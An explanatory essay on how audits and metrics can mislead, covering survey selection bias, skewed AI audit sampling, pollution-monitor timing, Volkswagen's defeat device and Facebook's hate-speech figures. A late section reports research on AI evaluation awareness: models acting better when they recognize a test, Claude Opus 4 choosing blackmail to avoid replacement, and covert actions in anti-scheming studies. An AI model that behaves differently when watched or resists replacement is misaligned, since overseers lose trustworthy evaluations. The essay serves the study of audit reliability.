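A large data set can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng began this work after an agency asked which to trust more, a 5% survey or administrative records on 80% of the population. In a similar comparison, with a 1% survey that 60% of people answer, he calculates that the 80% records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, the limit is about 13 times. High coverage therefore gives some protection, but judging whether it is enough requires some knowledge of ρ.

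### Surveys where someone knew the answer

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everything in the sample has R = 1 and a correlation requires R to vary. Measuring ρ requires a case where the true figure becomes known later, such as an election. Using a large online survey of American voters in 2016, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. He guessed that all the polls before that election had together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that ρ, an estimate from their answers would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

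Governments counted vaccine doses, so researchers could again check survey estimates against official figures. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose.

The largest, Delphi–Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. It drew random samples of active Facebook users and invited them through their news feeds. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 responses every two weeks. It chose households at random from the bureau's address list, but only from the approximately 81% for which it had an email address or mobile number. Axios–Ipsos collected about 1,000 responses per wave. Its panel came from a random sample of postal addresses, and the company gave tablets and internet access to members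 who had no internet at home.

By mid-May 2021, Delphi–Facebook overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios–Ipsos by 4.2. The official count may also be wrong, but even if it were off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook would still be between 14 and 20 points too high. The 95% intervals of Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and Delphi–Facebook's were too narrow to see on a graph.

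In April, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. When half the population has had a first dose, a random sample of ten people will typically misestimate that share by about 16 percentage points, and the survey's error was at least as large.

Two of these surveys started with a random sample but ended up unrepresentative. Delphi–Facebook sampled its users at random, but not everyone uses Facebook and not every user answers. In its weighted results, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points lower than in the population, and other surveys found that these people were less likely to have had the vaccine. Small surveys can go wrong in the same way. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

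The same Facebook survey ran in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a telephone survey by the polling organization CVoter. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, while CVoter's had about 2,700 and overestimated it by 14. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for CVoter's.

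The Indian figures also show that ρ alone doesn't measure error. The Facebook survey's ρ was about half as large in India as in the United States (0.0040 against 0.0079), yet its average error was about three times as large. The survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population in India, so the second factor in the identity, √((N − n)/n), was 224 there instead of about 33.

Yang and colleagues also found that these surveys were better at estimating changes and differences in uptake than its level. The Facebook survey's median effective sample size was 10,113 for the week-to-week change in American uptake and 1,999 for the gap between women and men, compared with 15 for the level. Subtracting one biased figure from another cancels much of the bias they share. Bradley and colleagues, however, found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. The two findings are consistent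 because the median weekly error was only 0.7 points, but an error of that size in the same direction every week adds up to about 10 points in 14 weeks.

A skewed audit could show fairly well whether an assistant had become safer since last month, provided the skew stayed the same. This is less useful for governance checks, because a ceiling of 2.5% applies to the level rather than the change, and the skew can distort the measured level.

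### Selecting on purpose

The errors in these surveys were honest by the definitions used earlier. The people who ran the surveys had no stake in a high vaccination figure, and they took steps to reduce bias.

The same identity holds when someone selects the sample on purpose, but ρ is then a choice instead of an accident. In the invented example, ρ can't fall below about −0.0205, which it reaches when the sample contains no dangerous replies and the measured rate is zero. A shift in ρ from 0 to about −0.02 is therefore enough to turn a fair audit into a worthless one. The audit gives the wrong verdict well before ρ reaches that limit. With a true rate of 4% and a ceiling of 2.5%, the assistant will usually pass once dangerous replies are less than about 62% as likely as others to enter the sample.

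Past values of ρ are also less useful for correcting a company's figures than for correcting polls. Meng hopes that ρ values from one election can help correct polls at the next, because they reflect how people tend to behave when a pollster contacts them. But a company that knows how the overseer corrects its figures can change its selection in response.

It is hard to tell from a sample whether someone skewed it on purpose. The person selecting replies doesn't need to know which ones are dangerous. They can select by any trait linked to danger, such as the topic, the user's language or, if inspectors announce their visits, the date. Many of these choices can be justified on other grounds, as the privacy filter can.

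### Sampling what AI systems do

AI systems should be easier to sample than people in one respect. A developer that has kept a log of every reply can sample from it at random, without the gaps that arise when people decline to take part in a survey.

Developers often don't sample this way, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026). Many conversations reach a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged them or a reviewer noticed them. The researchers illustrate the possible effect with PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Every reply has a rating, so the true averages are known. The users had also chosen which replies to continue the conversation with, and they rated those 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1.

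Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a chosen reply was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. With 5% of the ratings, or about 3,400, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating had a magnitude of about 0.03. By Meng's formula, an estimate from those ratings is about as accurate as one from 60 ratings drawn at random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time. When the researchers sampled at random within each category, the intervals contained the true averages between 94% and 96% of the time with all seven estimation methods.

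The researchers created this skew themselves, matching it to the bias of a typical opt-in online survey, so the experiment doesn't show how skewed real review queues are. The skew made the models look worse than they were. Reviewing mainly what users complain about will tend to do the same, so a check based on such a sample could fail a system that should pass.

Kawano and colleagues recommend probability sampling, in which every reply has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This is already practical on a large scale. They cite work at Pinterest that uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of the platform's content breaks its rules. Probability sampling doesn't ensure that the log is complete or settle who should draw the sample, and an overseer may have to draw it.

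Benchmarks are further from this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how each benchmark's questions were chosen. Of these, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% used it for part of the set. Only 17.1% used any random or stratified sampling (random sampling within defined groups), and 7.0% used random sampling alone.

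In one of their examples, a convenient source introduces an unintended bias. A benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The benchmark figures are not quite comparable with the rest of the evidence in this section. An assistant's replies over a year form a definite population, but nobody has a list of all possible reasoning problems, so N has no clear value and no one can calculate ρ. A random sample from a poor list is also poor. The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and it doesn't show how companies choose the tests they give to regulators.

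### Can reweighting repair the sample?

A developer accused of using a skewed sample can reply that statisticians routinely correct such samples by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. Sometimes this removes the skew completely.

Suppose 8 million of the assistant's 10 million replies answer routine questions and 1% of those are dangerous, while 2 million answer hard questions and 16% of those are dangerous. That makes 400,000 dangerous replies, or 4%. The audit contains 93,000 routine replies, of which 930 are dangerous, and 7,000 hard ones, of which 1,120 are dangerous, for the same total of 2,050 as before. Hard questions make up only 7% of the audit but 20% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its true share gives the correct rate, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.0%.

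This worked because difficulty was the only thing linking danger to selection. Among the hard questions, a dangerous reply was as likely as a safe one to enter the audit. If it were only half as likely as a safe one, perhaps because of the privacy filter, the audit could still contain the same 100,000 replies with the same grades, and the weighted figure would still be 4.0%. But the true rate among hard questions would be 27.6%, and the overall rate 6.3%. Since the sample is identical in both cases, no analysis of it can show which one is real. Kawano and colleagues make the general point that one can't validate assumptions about selection using only the graded cases.

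An unrepresentative sample can be corrected when the person drawing it has set the chances of selection. An auditor who samples hard questions at five times the rate of routine ones can divide each result by its known chance of selection, and the estimate will be right on average. A developer who guesses those chances afterwards can do the same arithmetic, but the estimate is only as good as the guesses. Meng adds that small errors in these guesses can badly distort the estimate, because a case judged very unlikely to be selected receives an enormous weight.

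Weighting left large errors in the vaccine surveys. Household Pulse weighted its results by race and education and was still more than ten points too high in late May. CVoter's weighted sample closely matched the Indian population on age, sex, education and urban–rural split, yet it overestimated uptake by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only Delphi–Facebook's age and gender categories. The result was 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook itself was 11 points too high, so most of the difference came from who had answered and not from the weights.

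Outside information can help correct errors caused by an unrepresentative sample. From June 2021, another American survey, AP–NORC, weighted its results to the official vaccination count, which set ρ for uptake to zero by design. Because the survey's uptake estimate now matches the official figure by construction, it can't be used to check that figure, but the weighting may improve answers to related questions. Yang and colleagues estimated vaccine hesitancy by combining the American Facebook survey with official uptake figures, and the median effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. The second number is probably too high, because there was no official figure for hesitancy. They instead treated estimates based on Axios–Ipsos as the truth, and their correction also relied on Axios–Ipsos for the relationship between uptake and hesitancy.

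For AI systems, the outside information increasingly comes from another model. A language model acting as a judge scores every reply in the log, people grade a sample, and the average difference between the human and judge scores on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall score. This works even with a poor judge if the sample is random, but Kawano and colleagues point out that a skewed sample can skew the correction too. In the PRISM data, users rated the replies they had chosen about 28 points higher than the ones they had rejected. The judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points, so they didn't reflect most of the difference that had skewed the sample, even though the judge had read every conversation in full.

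## Choosing the time, place and conditions of the test

Random sampling protects an auditor only if the thing she samples stays the same whether or not she measures it. Suppose the invented assistant normally gives dangerous replies 4% of the time, and its developer knows that the auditor will sample replies from the first week of March. For that week, the developer runs a slower, more expensive version that gives dangerous replies only 2% of the time. The auditor samples at random from all of that week's replies, the doctors grade every reply correctly, and the assistant passes under the 2.5% ceiling. The 2% rate is accurate for that week, but it is only half the assistant's rate during the rest of the year.

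In the vaccine surveys, vaccinated people were more likely to be sampled, whereas here being sampled changes the value being measured. Drawing more replies from the same week won't reveal the problem. Someone has to measure the assistant when its developer isn't expecting a test, or in a way the developer can't influence.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, gives two reasons why reactions to monitoring are hard to detect. Usually nobody takes independent measurements while the regulator is away. Inspectors also tend to go where they already suspect trouble, so comparing inspected with uninspected periods mixes the reaction to an inspection with the effects of whatever prompted it. American air monitoring happens to avoid both problems.

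### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for particulate matter, the small particles that pollute outdoor air, and judges each county by readings from monitors on the ground. A county that exceeds a limit must impose stricter permits on its factories, and if the violation continues, the EPA can block highway projects there. Most of these monitors draw air through a filter that staff then collect and analyze. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the monitors ran every sixth day.

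The EPA publishes the dates of its six-day sampling schedule before each year begins. The dates fall on every day of the week in turn, so they would give a fair sample of the year if nobody reacted to the schedule.

To find out whether anybody did, Zou used 13 years of readings from a NASA satellite that estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. The satellite passes over on both monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, the air held 1.6% more particles on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored one, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from each other.

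Zou then looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. It didn't appear around sites that monitor every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the six-day calendar but aren't tied to a legal limit. Weather or a quirk in the satellite data would probably have produced a gap in these places too.

The most convincing test involves 490 sites that stopped monitoring every sixth day. The calendar still applied to the rest of the country, so Zou knew which days would have been monitored. While these sites operated, pollution was about 2.1% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap closed after the sites were retired, because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Monitoring had apparently led people to cut pollution one day in six, without polluting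 more on the other five to make up for it.

The gap was also larger when a county was at greater risk of exceeding the annual limit for fine particles, which was then 15 micrograms per cubic meter. After a month in which the county's average had exceeded that level, the gap was more than 7%. There was no detectable gap when pollution had been far below the limit. Counties with many wood-products manufacturers were more likely to have a large gap. These plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift production between days more easily than a coal power plant that runs around the clock.

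Factories probably did not arrange all this among themselves. The penalties fall on counties, and local officials see last month's monitor readings, which factories usually don't. Zou therefore examined the warnings that local agencies issue when they expect bad air, which ask the public to drive less and use less energy. Agencies have some discretion over when to issue them. Counting only the first day of each episode, agencies issued 6,232 warnings, and about 100 more of these fell on monitored days than the usual pattern would explain. A warning was about 10% more likely on a monitored day. Earlier research had found that such warnings cut daily traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%, so they can plausibly lower a reading.

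This is good evidence that officials took the calendar into account, but it doesn't show which officials did. The warnings may also explain only part of the gap, since Zou couldn't observe whether agencies made similar requests to factories.

A gap of 1.6% makes no difference for most counties, but it can determine whether a county near the limit passes. If ground readings follow the satellite's, a site that measures only on the cleaner days understates its average by about 1.3%. A county with a true three-year average of 15.1 would report 14.9 and meet the limit of 15. This conversion is rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air above a site at about 10:30 in the morning, while a monitor samples air near the ground over 24 hours.

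At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove most of the problem, probably because cutting pollution twice as often costs more. Zou still found a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

Even monitors that are supposed to record air quality every day sometimes don't, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines these gaps. State and local agencies operate the monitors and are generally allowed to miss up to 25% of scheduled readings in a quarter. The EPA leaves the missing days out of its calculations, which amounts to assuming that the air on those days was like the air on the rest.

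The study begins with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution, and traffic backed up for days. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around the closure, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction. A single gap can't show whether the monitor was shut off deliberately, and this one began three days before the lanes closed.

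Mu and colleagues therefore examined how often the monitor recorded when Jersey City issued pollution alerts. Alerts are based on forecasts, so they show what local officials expected. The monitor normally recorded on 88% of scheduled days. In the week around 21 alerts, its rate was 10 percentage points lower, and on the day of the alert and the day before, it was almost 29 points lower. To test whether chance could explain this, they assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. Only 1.4% of the random assignments gave a difference as large as the real one.

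They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With a cut-off of 5%, chance alone would flag about 68 monitors. The test flagged 159 (11.7%). After a correction meant to keep false alarms to about one in 20 of the flagged monitors, about 71 (5.2%) remained. The test can also flag monitors that recorded more often around alerts, but the excess over chance came from monitors that recorded less often.

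The flagged monitors cluster in certain cities. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area and 1 of 29 in the Chicago area. Flagged monitors were also more common in counties that had violated a federal limit. Faulty equipment could explain these results only if it followed the same pattern, and several models trained to predict missing readings from the weather did no better than always guessing that the monitor was working.

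The researchers estimated fine-particle levels on the missing days from other monitors within 20 miles. At the flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and the missing days included more very polluted ones than the recorded days did. At the other monitors, the missing days looked similar to the recorded ones. A second method using satellite data gave nearly the same result.

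EPA officials who heard these findings offered the innocent explanation that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for a pollution episode. The statistics can't exclude this, but a monitor that is offline on high-pollution days understates pollution even if the reason is maintenance.

The EPA treats gaps more strictly in its Acid Rain Program. If a power plant's hourly record of sulfur dioxide is less than 90% complete, the agency fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours, so a plant gains nothing from a missing reading.

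### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

The differences in the air studies are mostly a few percent. In the Volkswagen case, emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the legal limit.

Engineers at West Virginia University found excess diesel emissions on the road without looking for fraud. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They measured nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometer. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and car B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Car C was at or below the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times as much as allowed.

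Cars A and B also went through the official test cycle on rollers at a California state laboratory. Car A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometer and car B 0.016, so both passed easily. The readings hardly varied between repeats.

Several ordinary explanations didn't fit. The engineers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. The official cycle includes a cold start, which normally increases emissions, while the cars on the road were already warm, so that difference should have made road emissions lower. Car C's results make it unlikely that the portable instruments read too high. Car C used the same general type of emissions control as car B, so the technology could work on the road.

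Thompson and colleagues made no accusations and limited their conclusions to the three cars. They suggested that some of car A's emissions had a technical cause involving the periodic cleaning of its soot filter. Car B averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for an engineering problem.

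The report also didn't name the cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two with high emissions as Volkswagens. The EPA had already made the explanation public in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015, sixteen months after the road test results came out. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

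The software recognized the test from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The test had to be standardized so that results could be compared between cars, but this also made it easy to recognize.

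The evidence of intent is unusually strong. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. In the plea agreement, it accepted the government's statement of facts as true.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

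Cars can also emit much more on the road than in the official figures when nobody has broken a rule. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the grid and an engine that burns fuel. Its carbon dioxide emissions depend heavily on how often the owner charges it, so the European test procedure measures the car in both modes and combines the results using an assumed share of electric driving:

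official figure = s × (emissions in electric mode) + (1 − s) × (emissions in engine mode)

The assumed share of distance driven electrically, s, rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 grams per kilometer on its engine. If s is 84%, the official figure is 24 grams per kilometer. If the owner actually drives 27% of the distance electrically, the car emits about 110 grams per kilometer, more than four times the official figure.

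Those two percentages are close to reality. New cars in the European Union now carry meters that record their fuel use, providing the same kind of independent check as Zou's satellite. In a March 2024 report, the European Commission compared the meter data with the official figures for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. In 2025, Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for fully electric cars, used EU data on cars registered in 2023 to put the ratio for plug-in hybrids at 4.9. It estimated that owners drove 27% of the distance in electric mode, while the official procedure assumed 84%.

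The assumed share is part of the rule, so a manufacturer that follows the procedure exactly will get the misleading figure. Because the problem was in the specification, the EU changed the rule rather than prosecuting anyone. In 2023 it adopted amendments to lower the assumed share in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027. For a car with an electric range of about 60 kilometers, the share was to fall from around 80% to about half, and then to about a third.

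Manufacturers still had a choice, because the procedure rewarded them for selling plug-in hybrids whether or not buyers charged them. If a company pays for its drivers' petrol but not their electricity at home, its plug-in hybrids will meet the standard on paper but run mostly on petrol.

### Fire tests of cladding and insulation

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed many parties, including the makers of the cladding panels and insulation, whom it accused of "systematic dishonesty".

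Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was a foam board called RS5000, made by Celotex. To sell it for tall buildings, Celotex commissioned large-scale fire tests of complete walls containing the board. The first wall failed in early 2014. A second passed that May, with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical positions. The test report didn't mention the magnesium oxide boards, and Celotex marketed RS5000 as acceptable for buildings over 18 meters tall. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the tests, was complicit.

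The instruments may have recorded the temperatures on the second wall accurately, but the wall was not the one the report described or one a builder would put up. Leaving the boards out of the report goes beyond metric laundering because it made the description of the test false.

Kingspan, another insulation maker, applied a test result to walls that the test had not covered, a failure of external validity that the company knew about. A wall containing its K15 board had passed the large-scale test in 2005. Such a test assesses the whole wall, because the same board may behave quite differently behind other panels or with other gaps and barriers. According to the inquiry, Kingspan nevertheless claimed for years that the result made K15 suitable for tall buildings in general, and kept selling it after tests on other walls in 2007 and 2008 had gone disastrously.

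The panels on Grenfell Tower came from Arconic. Builders could rivet them flat or fold them into hanging trays called cassettes, and most of the panels at Grenfell were cassettes. Arconic's own tests from 2005 onward showed that cassettes performed much worse in a fire than riveted panels, so a test result for one shape was no guide to the other. The inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were.

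### AI models that recognize a test

The text an AI model receives in a test often differs from what users write. A test may describe an oddly convenient opportunity to do something wrong, or a company whose emails are all about one subject. A model may recognize from such signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, the test overstates how well it behaves in normal use, even when the graders judge every reply correctly.

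Suppose the invented assistant recognizes 60% of the test questions as test questions. It answers those questions dangerously 1% of the time and the others 4% of the time. Its measured rate of dangerous answers is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%, so it passes under the 2.5% ceiling. If it never mistakes a real user for a tester, it answers users dangerously 4% of the time.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested, in its reply or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's published account of how it tested the model, reported such remarks in about 13% of the conversations from its automated audits. This count can miss a lot, because a model may distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. The count may also include remarks that don't affect the model's behavior.

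Another way to test whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. These figures show that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it would notice unprompted.

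Neither method measures how much behavior changes. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

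This result doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the researchers didn't decide which runs the model would believe were real, and the runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model that is about to choose blackmail might be more likely to write beforehand that the situation is real.

Experiments that directly change a model's belief that it is being tested are better evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) altered how much a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test. Awareness of a test reduced covert actions, such as withholding information from a user, and its absence increased them. The paper's main result is that extra training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, so the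 researchers couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Anthropic tried something similar on Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of internal activity that it had linked to recognizing tests. In some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often, which supports the idea that awareness of being tested had been improving its results. But suppressing these patterns can affect more than test recognition, so the size of the change is hard to interpret.

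By 2026 the problem was affecting what evaluators were willing to conclude. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, saw so much evaluation awareness in preliminary tests that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of many governments, notes that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

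Nobody has a reliable general figure for how much evaluation awareness distorts results. The effect differs between models and between tests, and most of the evidence comes from artificial situations designed to provoke bad behavior. Awareness probably matters less for a test of ordinary medical questions, which look much the same whether a patient or an auditor sends them. It's also unclear how often models misclassify real use as testing, which would make their behavior in the two settings more similar.

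### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

People often compare evaluation awareness to the Volkswagen software, and the two are exactly alike in one respect. In both cases, the system detects signs that it is being tested and changes its behavior, so the test accurately measures behavior that won't occur in ordinary use.

The Volkswagen case differs from that of an AI model in intent. Volkswagen installed software to pass the test, and a court could hold the company responsible for it. Developers train AI models on text that includes discussion of how people test AI systems, then reward good behavior in exercises that often resemble tests. A model could therefore learn to behave best in test-like situations without anyone intending it. A developer that discovers this and publishes it in a system card is in a very different position from Volkswagen, although one that discovers it and keeps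 quiet may not be.

An AI model also has no equivalent of Volkswagen's software that a developer could remove. The EPA could require Volkswagen to modify its cars and then test them on the road again, but a model's ability to recognize a test seems to be linked to its general ability to understand its situation, which users want it to have. Engineers can also measure nitrogen oxides in the same units in a laboratory and on a mountain road, whereas a developer studying a model's behavior in real use has to find and judge the relevant conversations, in which serious misbehavior may be rare.

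The air monitors are a closer comparison in some ways. Zou's 1.6% gap probably came from many people responding to the same incentive, perhaps without anyone planning it as a whole. But the monitors' problem was mainly that people knew the dates. Keeping the date secret would also defeat the developer who runs a better version of the assistant for one week in March, but it wouldn't help with a model that recognizes a test from the wording of the questions.

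## Choosing the indicator and the formula

Suppose the invented assistant's auditor has avoided every problem described so far. She draws 1,000 questions at random, the developer doesn't know when she is testing, and the doctors grade every reply correctly. The assistant refuses 200 questions and answers 800, and 24 of its answers are dangerous. If she divides 24 by all 1,000 questions, the rate is 2.4% and the assistant passes under the 2.5% ceiling, but if she divides by the 800 answers, the rate is 3.0% and it fails.

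Sorting the questions by topic produces more figures. If 100 questions are about drug mixtures and 15 of them get dangerous answers, the rate for that topic is 15%. The other 900 questions get 9 dangerous answers, or 1%. The unweighted average of the two rates is 8%.

All these figures are arithmetically correct. The 2.4% is the chance that a question leads to dangerous advice, while the 3.0% is the chance that an answer is dangerous. The lower figure counts refusals as safe, which is reasonable if a refusal does no harm but misleading if the person asking has chest pain. Someone has to choose which figure to report, and the developer will prefer the 2.4%.

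### Facebook's proactive rate

For several years Facebook reported a "proactive rate" for hate speech. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) defines it as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it. The rate was 23.6% at the end of 2017 and about 95% in late 2020. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) puts it at over 97% by October 2021.

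In round, invented numbers, suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 4,000 of them, and its software found 3,880 of those first.

proactive rate = 3,880 / 4,000 = 97%

removal rate = 4,000 / 100,000 = 4%

The first calculation leaves out the 96,000 posts that Facebook missed. If Facebook had removed only 100 posts, 97 of them found by software, the proactive rate would still be 97%.

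The 4% is close to what Facebook's own staff believed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to journalists. A study from that year, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that the company might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. An excerpt in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* describes even this as optimistic, because earlier, more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%.

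Accounts of these estimates use different denominators. According to Kissane's excerpt, Facebook deletes less than 5% of the hate speech people *post*. The Wall Street Journal article carried by Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that the removed posts generated 3% to 5% of the *views* of hate speech. These quantities could be very different because one viral post can get more views than thousands of obscure ones.

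A company can also raise its proactive rate by removing less. According to the Journal, Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and had made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. In the invented example, 120 of the 4,000 removals followed a complaint. If that number drops to 40 and the software performs as before, the proactive rate rises to 3,880 / 3,920, or 99%, while the removal rate falls to 3.92%. The Journal reports that Facebook's changes made the technology look more successful than it was. That doesn't establish Facebook's motive, which could have been simply to save reviewers' time.

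Many people misread the figure. Kissane collects reports from 2020 in which Ars Technica and other outlets said Facebook caught about 95% of hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, made a similar mistake about terrorist propaganda. On April 10, 2018, he told senators that software flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content that Facebook took down. The next day he told a House committee that the software could take down 99% of such content "in our system", which is a claim about all the terrorist content on Facebook rather than just the content it removed.

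### Prevalence, and what it averages away

Rosen, then the Facebook vice president responsible for this work, replied to the leaks by agreeing that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and wrote that critics were misconstruing it. He also objected to the removal rate, because it leaves out posts that Facebook shows to fewer people instead of deleting. Facebook's software deletes a post automatically only when it rates the post as very likely to be hate speech, since a lower threshold would also catch posts that describe or condemn hate speech. Facebook may reduce the distribution of posts that fall below that threshold.

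Rosen preferred prevalence, the share of all content views on Facebook that are views of hate speech. The company estimates it by sampling views and having reviewers label what people saw. Prevalence was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020 and about 0.05% a year later.

This is a good reply because prevalence includes the posts the software missed, and counting views brings it closer to the harm people suffer. But prevalence can be low even when Facebook removes only a small share of the posts. If the 96,000 remaining posts in the invented example collect 5 million of 10 billion views, prevalence is 0.05% even though Facebook removed only 4% of the posts.

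But most of those 10 billion views are of things like holiday photographs. If people watch enough extra cooking videos to double total views, prevalence will halve without anyone seeing less hate speech. An average over all users can also hide heavy exposure within a small group. If the 5 million hateful views all go to 1% of users, and those users view as much content per person as everyone else, hate speech makes up 5% of their 100 million views.

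Averaging over countries has the same effect. Kissane quotes an internal study's estimate that Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan. Suppose 10,000 of the invented posts come from a country with that rate and 90,000 from elsewhere. Facebook removes 23 of the first group and 3,977 of the second, so its worldwide removal rate is still 4%. According to another internal document, cited by The Wire, Facebook never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in India because it lacked software for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook has said publicly that its software covers both languages, and because the document is undated, it isn't clear whether the gap still exists.

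Prevalence also depends on what the company counts as a violation. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped searching proactively for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes prevalence afterwards as "largely unchanged for most problem areas". A post that the new rules permit can't add to prevalence however many people see it, so the steady figure is weak evidence that users' experience stayed the same.

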